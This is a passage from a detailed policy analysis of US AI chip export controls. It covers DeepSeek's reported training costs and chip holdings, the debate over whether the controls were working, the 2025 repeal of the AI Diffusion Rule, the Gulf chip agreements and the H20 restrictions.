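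The last big saving, in memory, matters mainly for running the model. A language model stores some numbers about each token it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. Llama 3.1 stores 516 kilobytes per token. V3 compresses the same information to 70. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 can handle, the difference is:

- Llama 3.1: 128,000 × 516 KB ≈ 66 gigabytes
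- V3: 128,000 × 70 KB ≈ 9 gigabytes

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. One chip can serve more users when it has less to store, and it can answer them faster because it has less to read for each new token. V3 can also predict the token after next. This second prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so the model generates text about 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek needed this speed for training too, since R1 learned by generating millions of long attempts at problems.

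### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported the hours that its H800s had spent on V3:

- main training on 14.8 trillion tokens: 2,664,000
- further training on longer texts: 119,000
- fine-tuning afterwards: 5,000

The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. The cluster had 2,048 chips, so the main training took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

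The claimed 2,664,000 chip-hours for V3's main training is plausible. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. To finish in the claimed time, each chip had to perform about 386 trillion operations a second. This is 39 percent of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 20 percent in 8-bit, so the claim does not require unusually fast chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict a similar figure of about 2.5 million hours. It concluded that V3 followed the known relation between a model's size, its data and the computing power it needs.

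The dollar figure is accurate for what it covers, but it leaves out most of what a company spends to create such a model:

- earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data, which the technical report explicitly excludes;
- the purchase of the chips and the construction of the data center, for which the $2 rent is only a notional substitute;
- the engineers' salaries;
- the training of an earlier reasoning model in the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3;
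- the cost of running the finished model for the public.

Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of such omissions, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had openly stated the main exclusion, and the confusion arose when commentators compared the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend in total. CSIS defended DeepSeek on the same grounds, but made a small error in writing that the figure omits fine-tuning, since the table includes 5,000 hours for it.

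The proper comparison for V3's training cost is the cost of one American training run. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much.

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. R1 started from V3. For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 attempts, a program checked the answers, and the training made the steps in the successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero, a first version trained this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the mathematics test in the table above. Its training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Including preparing examples and training R1 itself, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. This sum excludes V3's $5.6 million and earlier experiments that Guo and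 colleagues mention, which used a smaller model and older A100 chips.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The V3 training run used 2,048 H800s, but a company's other chips matter just as much, because engineers use them for the experiments that precede such a run. Estimates of DeepSeek's total differed widely. The *Financial Times* reported that High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the United States restricted them. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek also had about 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It put their spending on servers at $1.63 billion.

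The following table takes SemiAnalysis's numbers, as CSIS gives them, and converts each type of chip into H100s according to its TPP.

| Chip | Number | Legal to sell to China | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2022 | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 | 4,500 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

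Amodei compared DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips with the fleets of the big American companies and guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of them. That may be right by number of chips, but half of DeepSeek's are H20s, which are weak at training. DeepSeek's Hopper chips equaled about 24,500 H100s in arithmetic speed, while Musk's Colossus data center alone had 200,000 H100s by the time CSIS wrote in March. DeepSeek was therefore at a larger disadvantage in training than Amodei's comparison suggests.

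The 10,000 H100s are the only chips in the table that must have been smuggled. They make up a sixth of the total by number and more than a third by arithmetic speed. DeepSeek never confirmed that it had any, and it had an obvious reason not to. Some Chinese media claimed that R1 had trained on H100s, but DeepSeek's paper lists only H800s for the final runs. At least for V3, the engineering supports the paper's account. As the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, many of the methods make most sense for a company coping with slow links between chips, and a company with enough H100s would have had little reason to use them.

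Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". This does not contradict SemiAnalysis, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 entirely on legal H800s while using smuggled H100s for other work. Nvidia also sells mostly through server makers and distributors, so it cannot be sure where every chip ends up.

DeepSeek's own evidence suggests a smaller number. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over 2,000. That figure covers only one cluster, so High-Flyer could still have had thousands of H800s elsewhere.

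The strongest accusation so far came from the House Select Committee on China. Its report of April 16, 2025, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, called the company a serious threat to national security, and the committee opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales across Asia, according to FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025). The House Select Committee on China's *The Select* (2025) said that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia chips through shell companies and outside vendors despite the restrictions. The committee's report also alleged that Huang had directed Nvidia to design a chip that could get around the controls, according to MLex's *House report says DeepSeek is national security threat* (2025).

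These complaints differ because buying H100s through a shell company would break the law, whereas Nvidia acted legally when it designed the H800 and H20 to fall below published thresholds. The remedy for such designs is a better threshold. DeepSeek's use of thousands of Nvidia chips does not prove a violation, since 2,048 legally sold H800s would fit that description.

### The case that the controls were failing

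The argument that controls had backfired appeared within days of the market fall. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently. American engineers could add more chips, while Chinese engineers had to find better ways to train models, so "scarcity fosters innovation". The commentary predicted that China would eventually make leading chips of its own, and would then have both the chips and the more efficient methods. It recommended that the United States try to outrun China through investment and light regulation of AI, since attempts to hold back a rival could speed up its progress. The legal scholar Angela Zhang also called China's gains in efficiency a direct response to the restrictions.

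Another version of the argument is that, whatever caused the efficiency, chip controls may rest on a wrong assumption. If a company can match o1 with far less computing power, the best AI may not require huge numbers of advanced chips. Rhodium Group observed that R1 encouraged people who already held this view. An essay for the Hinrich Foundation (2025) similarly concluded that Washington's strategy of denying technology to China was not preventing Chinese breakthroughs.

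The Brookings commentary also listed two older weaknesses in the export controls, the black market in chips and the remote use of chips in other countries. Both are real, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to economize. The more chips Chinese companies gained access to by these routes, the less pressure their engineers were under to use them efficiently.

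Another worry was that controls would make China self-reliant. On February 17, at a meeting that Liang also attended, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about the supply of advanced chips. Ren was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. A ban on Nvidia's best chips helps such an effort because customers who might have bought American chips buy from Huawei instead.

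DeepSeek's success is poor evidence for this point, however, because the company trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips. Lin and Heim wrote that it did so because Chinese chips were in shorter supply, were lower in quality and had weaker software. They estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation.

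### The case that the controls were working

Supporters of controls explained DeepSeek's success more simply. They said it had good engineers and many chips, most of which it could have bought legally. American officials were slow to close the gap in the rules that let Nvidia sell the H800. People in government told CSIS that officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip for the new limits. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their connections to other chips. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in roughly that year, although this included chips for other uses.

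On this view, V3 showed the effect of a rule that BIS had already replaced. Lin and Heim argued that if BIS had corrected the rule sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s. To finish in the same 54 days, it would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 30,000 H20s. The 2023 rule would thus have made a model like V3 considerably more expensive without stopping a well-funded company from building it.

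Amodei replied to the claim about scarcity by arguing that V3 had not been unusually efficient. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, by about fourfold in his estimate. Lin and Heim's figures give almost the same rate. If better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, they cut the cost by a factor of 2.8 a year. Chips that double in performance for the same price every two years cut it by another factor of 1.4, for a combined factor of about 4.

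V3 came out up to a year after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so on the normal trend of falling costs, an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than Claude, at a level that would take about half the training cost to reach. Taking the quarter and halving it, a model as good as V3 should have cost an eighth as much as Claude. If Claude cost $30 million, that is $3.75 million, less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

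The result depends heavily on that factor of two, which is a competitor's opinion. If V3 and Claude were equally good, the expected cost would be $7.5 million, and V3 was somewhat better than the trend. Either way, the difference from the trend is small compared with the claims that DeepSeek had overturned the economics of AI. The unusual thing, as both Amodei and CSIS emphasized, was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

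Supporters also argued that the companies with the most chips benefit most from efficiency. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000. If both adopt a method that doubles the work each chip can do, they can train as if they had 200,000 and 20,000. The Chinese company is better off but still has a tenth of its rival's capacity. DeepSeek had published its methods in detail, so American companies could copy them. Huang's point about reasoning models rests on the same premise. If better models increase the demand for chips, a shortage of chips remains a handicap.

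This argument is sound if the aim is to stay ahead. It is weaker if the aim is to keep China from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can help plan cyberattacks, because every gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips required. If efficiency improves fourfold per year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power reaches the same level about 20 months later. Controls that preserve a tenfold gap can therefore delay China from reaching a given level, but cannot prevent it permanently.

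Supporters' best quotation came from Liang himself, who said in July 2024 that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also pointed to January 2025, when DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to serve new users.

CSIS also quotes Liang saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same result, and it attributes this to the H800. That explanation is doubtful, since DeepSeek had avoided nearly all of the delay that the H800's slower links would have caused.

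Unlike Liang, Amodei argued that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies, so the controls could not have been the main cause of its inventiveness. But if they constrained it so little, they had not yet achieved much. Amodei's case for the controls was mostly about the future. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, he argued, but probably not a hundred billion. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's few tens of thousands of chips did not mean the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop a company from getting that many.

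### Why one model could not settle it

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what would happen next.

| | If the controls were failing | If the controls were working |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Chinese developers stay more efficient than American ones | American developers adopt the published methods and catch up |
| The best models | China keeps pace as training runs grow | China falls further behind as its older chips become inadequate |
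| Daily operations | Chinese companies manage well with the chips they have | They delay models, limit users and look for Nvidia chips abroad |
| Chinese chips | They replace Nvidia's sooner because of the ban | They stay too few or too slow for leading models |

V3 and R1 could not serve as a test of these expectations, because such models were likely under both accounts. A skilled company with 2,048 H800s and a large stock of other chips could train V3 whether or not scarcity had made its engineers more resourceful. The training run was also too small for the controls to matter much, and R1's additional training was smaller still. Amodei noted that developers had only just begun to use this kind of training, and that at this stage spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains. A company with ten times the chips had not yet had time to use them to train a much better reasoning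 model.

DeepSeek's methods offer some evidence on whether scarcity caused its efficiency. DeepSeek clearly limited each token to four servers because of the restriction on the H800's links, which also made it more useful to overlap communication with arithmetic. These methods mainly recovered speed lost to the slower links. The largest saving came from mixture of experts, which American researchers had used years before the controls. Mixture of experts also requires more traffic between chips, so the slower links made it harder to use.

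A general shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek toward designs that save computing power. But High-Flyer had worked on fast, efficient computing for its trading business before any controls existed, and every large AI company had a financial reason to pursue efficiency. Lin and Heim added that if a shortage of chips were an advantage, small startups should lead the field.

Neither account can show how Chinese companies would have done without controls. CSIS thought it entirely possible that with unlimited chips they would have been ahead of American ones. It added that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so most of the chips withheld from China went to American companies. An opponent of controls could answer that DeepSeek would have been lazier with unlimited chips, but nobody could check either claim from a single release.

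A third explanation was that DeepSeek had learned from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities at low cost. OpenAI said in January that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this without permission. Early versions of DeepSeek's models often answered that they were ChatGPT, which CSIS considered strong evidence of distillation. Guo and colleagues deny that DeepSeek deliberately included other models' outputs in V3's basic training, but acknowledge that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could also have led DeepSeek's models to call themselves ChatGPT. To the extent that distillation contributed, V3's low cost reflected American spending as well as Chinese efficiency, and no limit on chip exports would have prevented distillation.

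The two sides could argue about a specific chip, the H20, which was still legal to sell to China. Reasoning models do much more of their computation at inference, where the H20's fast memory is an advantage. Amodei, Lin and Heim all wanted the government to ban those sales. In April the House committee recommended broader export controls and better enforcement, as PYMNTS reported in *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The Brookings commentary had used the same models to argue the opposite, that overly broad controls cost American companies sales and did little for American leadership in AI.

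## February to May 2025: the campaign against the Diffusion Rule and its repeal

BIS accepted comments on the Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, the day exporters had to start complying with most of it. The Trump administration therefore had about four months to keep the rule, change it or drop it.

Nvidia had attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it, arguing that it would not improve American security. Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centers in many countries, wanted to "flood the zone" with American products, a phrase quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the administration in February to remove the quantity limits for middle-group countries but was willing to keep the security standards. The European Commission complained that the rule treated some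 EU members worse than others.

Anthropic was the most prominent company in favor of the rule. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and the House Select Committee on China also supported it. In January, Pottinger and Dario Amodei had written a newspaper article calling for tighter chip controls.

The companies' positions matched their interests. Nvidia sells chips, and Oracle and Microsoft build data centers abroad. Anthropic buys computing power, so it stood to gain if more of the world's scarce chips stayed in the United States.

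### Chinese suppliers and lost sales

The most common objection was that the caps would drive customers to China. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a January commentary, predicted that the roughly 150 middle-group countries would not accept a permanent shortage of computing power. It argued that Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates could afford to invest in supply chains beyond the reach of American law, and that new chipmakers elsewhere would take the orders American companies had to refuse, leaving those companies with less money to develop the next generation of chips.

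Supporters of the rule replied that Huawei had almost nothing to export. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the speed of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its total processing performance (TPP) about 12,500, or 79 percent of an H100's. But according to Anthropic, only about a fifth of the older 910Bs came out of the factory without defects, a share that had not improved since 2020.

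Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump had put in charge of BIS, gave Congress an estimate in June 2025, a month after the repeal. He expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and to deliver most or all of them inside China. Even if all of them had been 910Cs and Huawei had exported every one, they would have equaled about 158,000 H100s:

200,000 × 12,500 / 15,800 ≈ 158,000

That is roughly what the Diffusion Rule would have let three countries license under their basic caps, and the rule capped about 120 countries. Large-scale backfill was therefore impossible in 2025, and the objection was really about later years.

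A week after the repeal, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement a day later. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took this as proof that the administration had dropped the rule just in time. The announcement does suggest that a government in the rule's middle group would consider Huawei. But 3,000 Ascends have at most the computing power of about 2,400 H100s, and under the Diffusion Rule a single Malaysian company could have bought 1,700 H100s every year without a license.

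The claim about lost sales also depended on supply. Anthropic pointed out that chips were scarce. The caps could not cost Nvidia much revenue as long as it sold everything it could make, but they would have started to hurt its sales once supply caught up with demand.

Anthropic saw the shortage as a reason to decide where the chips should go. Foreign governments were offering large subsidies and plenty of electricity, and Anthropic feared that the United States could depend on data centers abroad within three to five years. It compared this risk with chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The comparison is not exact, since American companies would own many of the foreign data centers, but the host government would control the land and power supply and could seize the chips in a crisis.

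### Partners in the second tier

The second objection was diplomatic. The middle group contained India, Israel and 19 of the 32 members of NATO, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. The European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division would also have complicated trade within the EU, where goods normally move freely. A German company would have had to check American export rules before sending its H100s to a data center in Poland.

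Defenders of the rule could answer that the caps were generous for most of these countries. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. The favored group also included Japan and the Netherlands, the countries whose controls on chipmaking machines the United States needed most.

This answer explains why the damage would have been limited, but it doesn't justify putting Poland below Spain. Carnegie thought the Biden administration had made a mistake and recommended adding the entire EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favored group, since they posed little smuggling risk. India needed a larger cap because it would reach 50,000 chips quickly. The rule also gave countries no way to earn a place in the favored group, so it looked like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries. A new list and a few added paragraphs could have corrected all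 of these faults.

### A rule too complex to run

Brookings also called the limits "byzantine" and compared them to central planning. It objected mainly to the status of universal validated end user, arguing that the cloud companies that obtained it would have a privileged position in the middle group and every reason to lobby regulators to preserve it, while newcomers would find it hard to get in. Brookings also expected each of these companies to concentrate on the three largest markets, leaving little for customers in smaller countries, because three countries at 7 percent each would use up 21 of the permitted 25 percent.

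The commentary overstated the shortage this would create. It left out the small orders that needed no license and the chips each country could license under its cap, so a small country would not have depended entirely on a few cloud companies. But the criticism of the 7 percent limit was reasonable. Carnegie also wanted to abolish it, arguing that the 25 percent limit and the security standards already provided the protection.

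Much of the rule's complexity came from exceptions that let buyers get chips without a license. Though complicated, the rule would have told buyers in advance what they had to do. A shorter rule could have required a license for every sale, but BIS would then have had to judge each one. Carnegie warned that replacing the rule with separate agreements would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, for which the government had too few people. The Biden administration spent months on G42 but never reached a broader agreement with the Emirates.

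### What Anthropic asked for

In its submission of April 29, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it:

- Countries with strong data-center security should be able to move to a better group or obtain more chips. Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
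- BIS should reduce the 1,700 H100s that a middle-group buyer could order without a license. Anthropic proposed no number and wanted the interagency committee that approves validated end users to choose one.
- BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

To make shell companies less useful, Carnegie suggested a limit of about 300 H100s that would double each year for three years as chips improved.

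Anthropic also urged the administration to leave the rule in force while it considered changes. The company argued that Chinese companies had been stockpiling chips before the May deadline and would use any delay to buy more. They had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the government restricted that chip in April.

Some of Anthropic's examples of smuggling did not involve leading AI chips. One was a woman who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly, but these were ordinary Intel desktop chips. Another was a case of 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million that had reached China through South Korea. At about $226 each, these can't have been leading AI chips, since Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each. Nvidia publicly mocked the fake belly story, and another involving live lobsters, as "tall tales".

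Anthropic cited a more relevant case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips. Anthropic linked the scheme to DeepSeek. At the H100 price Anthropic used, $390 million would buy at most about 16,600 chips, nearly ten times the license-free limit. Under the Diffusion Rule, the alleged smugglers would have needed a license or at least ten buyers with no visible connection.

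### The decision of May 13

A week before the deadline, Carnegie described an administration split into factions that agreed on little beyond rewriting the rule. Officials seemed likely to repeal it, keep the controls of 2022 and 2023, and add new ones for smuggling centers such as Malaysia and Thailand. Carnegie predicted that smugglers would then move, perhaps to India or Latin America, and that officials would have to chase them from country to country. BIS imposed controls on smuggling centers in November 2026, and its list included Brazil.

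In early May, BIS publicly called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the repeal followed "a week of promises to alter the policy".

On May 13 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it, and BIS would formalize the repeal with a regulation and issue a replacement later. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) blamed the rule for burdening companies and downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". It did not mention the risk that customers would turn to China.

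The first version of the same announcement said BIS was issuing guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. Taken literally, this meant that every company in China that ran a model on an Ascend was breaking American rules. BIS soon replaced the wording, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated release on May 16. The new version was still dated May 13 but referred only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascends. The change came days after Washington and Beijing agreed to a tariff truce. It did not satisfy China's Commerce Ministry, which warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law.

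### Three guidance documents

The guidance itself was less sweeping than the first announcement but stricter than the second one suggested. In BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the agency relied on an existing rule against buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item if one knows that someone has violated export controls in connection with it. BIS reasoned as follows:

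1. A Chinese designer of advanced chips probably used American software, or had the chips made on machines that depend on American technology. American law therefore covers the chips wherever they are.
2. The designer needed a license to send its plans to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. BIS had probably not granted these licenses, so the chips were probably illegal from the start.
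4. Anyone who has read the guidance now knows this, and so risks a violation by using the chips.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. A company could overcome the presumption by confirming with its supplier that the licenses existed, and it could obtain a chip solely to study the chip's capabilities. Otherwise it risked fines, imprisonment or the loss of access to American goods. The softer press release changed the tone more than the law. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concluded that the guidance amounted to a prohibition for Americans and foreigners alike.

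BIS could hardly enforce its guidance on Huawei chips against companies that operated only in China. But a cloud provider in Malaysia, for example, might also want Nvidia chips, so the guidance made Huawei a risky supplier for it just as the repeal made Nvidia's chips easier to buy.

The second document concerned the training of AI models for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing rules required a license if an exporter knew that its goods would help to develop weapons of mass destruction or serve military intelligence. BIS warned that these rules could apply to supplying chips to a cloud provider that would train models for a Chinese company. They could also apply to passing on chips already abroad and to any support from an American.

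Suppliers could still rent chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described a two-step test. Training a model for a Chinese customer was a warning sign that the supplier had to investigate. The supplier needed a license only if it then knew that the model was for weapons or military intelligence. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a supplier could not protect itself by avoiding the question. A Chinese shopping company, for example, could rent H100s in Singapore if nothing pointed to a military use.

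The third document listed warning signs of diversion, including a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, a buyer with only a home address, and a data center that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS also advised sellers to get written assurances and have someone inspect the site.

BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centers of at least 10 megawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site could hold around 7,000. The Diffusion Rule would have required a license for a purchase of that size in the middle group of countries. After the repeal, it was up to the seller to investigate. The guidance was not binding, but BIS could count a failure to follow it against a company in a later case.

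### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

BIS did not publish the promised repeal until November 19, 2026. For 18 months, the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations while BIS said publicly that it would not apply the rule.

This left the rules unclear for exporters. "Either fix it or don't," Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Laird advised following the published rules. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that was supposed to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

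Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. The Commerce Department argued that it had made no new rule, but had only started the process of repeal and told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

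GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) found that BIS had taken none of the formal steps to rescind the Diffusion Rule, so there was no repeal to review and the rule remained in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress, because it applied to every company, had no end date, and suspended all of the Diffusion Rule's requirements.

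GAO distinguished BIS's non-enforcement from ordinary enforcement discretion. When the Education Department gave student borrowers a year's relief from some penalties for missed payments, the payments were still due and interest still accumulated. BIS had acted as if the obligations no longer existed. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

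GAO could not force BIS to do anything, so the immediate risk to exporters was small. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to an ordinary Indian buyer without a license in August 2025 would technically have broken the law. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring such a case, so a future administration could have brought one until August 2030. The company would have had a good defense, since it had relied on BIS's announcement.

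Non-enforcement also cast doubt on an older and more important control. Since 2023, companies based in China had needed a license for advanced chips wherever they took delivery. Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. If BIS was not enforcing anything the Diffusion Rule had changed, one could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy H100s without a license. Baker McKenzie assumed in 2025 that the old requirement still applied. BIS confirmed this only on May 31, 2026, in guidance that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

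BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in a new regulation on Chinese remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it stated that it had never enforced the rule. The repeal removed both the caps and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new regulation only partly replaced the Diffusion Rule, since it set no worldwide system of caps.

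### The Gulf agreements

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced the repeal. Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just launched. The first order was for 18,000 GB300s, a faster version of Blackwell.

Two days later, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That is enough to power 2.5 million Blackwell chips, at about 2 kilowatts each including cooling. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, at least through 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would use the rest in their own Emirati data centers.

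The Emirates promised to align their security regulations with American ones and to prevent diversion. They also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. These were broad commitments between governments, and the public terms contained nothing like the Diffusion Rule's detailed requirements for guards, annual audits and customer lists.

G42's share of the 500,000 chips is a better figure to compare with the country cap than the total, because the cap did not apply to American companies with validated status. The table converts the rule's limits into B200s and assumes that the agreement ran for three years.

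| Limit or agreement | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| Basic country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 22,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | 44,000 |
| One national validated end user, by 2027 | 141,000 |
| G42's share of the preliminary agreement, 2025 to 2027 | 300,000 |
| American companies' share, 2025 to 2027 | 1,200,000 |

G42 could have received nearly seven times the higher country cap. Even if it had met every security condition and become a national validated end user, the Diffusion Rule would have limited it to less than half that many chips. The American companies would have had to own about 17 million chips to keep 1.2 million in the Emirates without exceeding 7 percent of their total.

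Licenses came slowly. Microsoft received some in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. In November, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The delay supported Carnegie's warning about negotiating with one country at a time. But G42's first license alone was about 60 percent larger than the basic three-year cap for all unvalidated buyers in the Emirates.

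In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring chip export licenses for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). After that, the number of licensed chips no longer showed how many the UAE could get. G42 also planned to become an American company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

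The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the Emirates' help in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as well as their trade with the United States and their investments there. The Diffusion Rule had also used chips as leverage, but mainly to obtain security measures for the chips. Under the new approach, a country could earn chips with military support and investment. It is hard to judge whether the United States got enough in return, since the Emirates might have helped against Iran anyway.

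On November 23, 2026, Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centers owned by American companies, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). If these are Blackwell chips, the other 100,000 are more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Qatar's unvalidated buyers through 2027, even if Qatar had reached an agreement with Washington.

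## April to August 2025: the H20 ban and the 15 percent deal

A month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened chip export controls on China. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

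### Why a slow chip mattered

The case for banning the H20 rested mostly on inference. The chip has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so it was an odd target for limiting ordinary training. DeepSeek's R1 had strengthened the inference case, because a reasoning model may generate ten thousand tokens before it gives a short answer, and the H20 can generate them sooner than the H100 because its memory is faster.

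The H20's advantage depends on the task. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so reading a long document takes mostly arithmetic, at which the H20 is slow. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights that serves one user at a time, the chips' top speeds imply roughly these times:

| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: 1,000-token question, 10,000-token answer | 175 seconds | 209 seconds |
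| Summary: 20,000-token document, 200-token answer | 13 seconds | 6 seconds |

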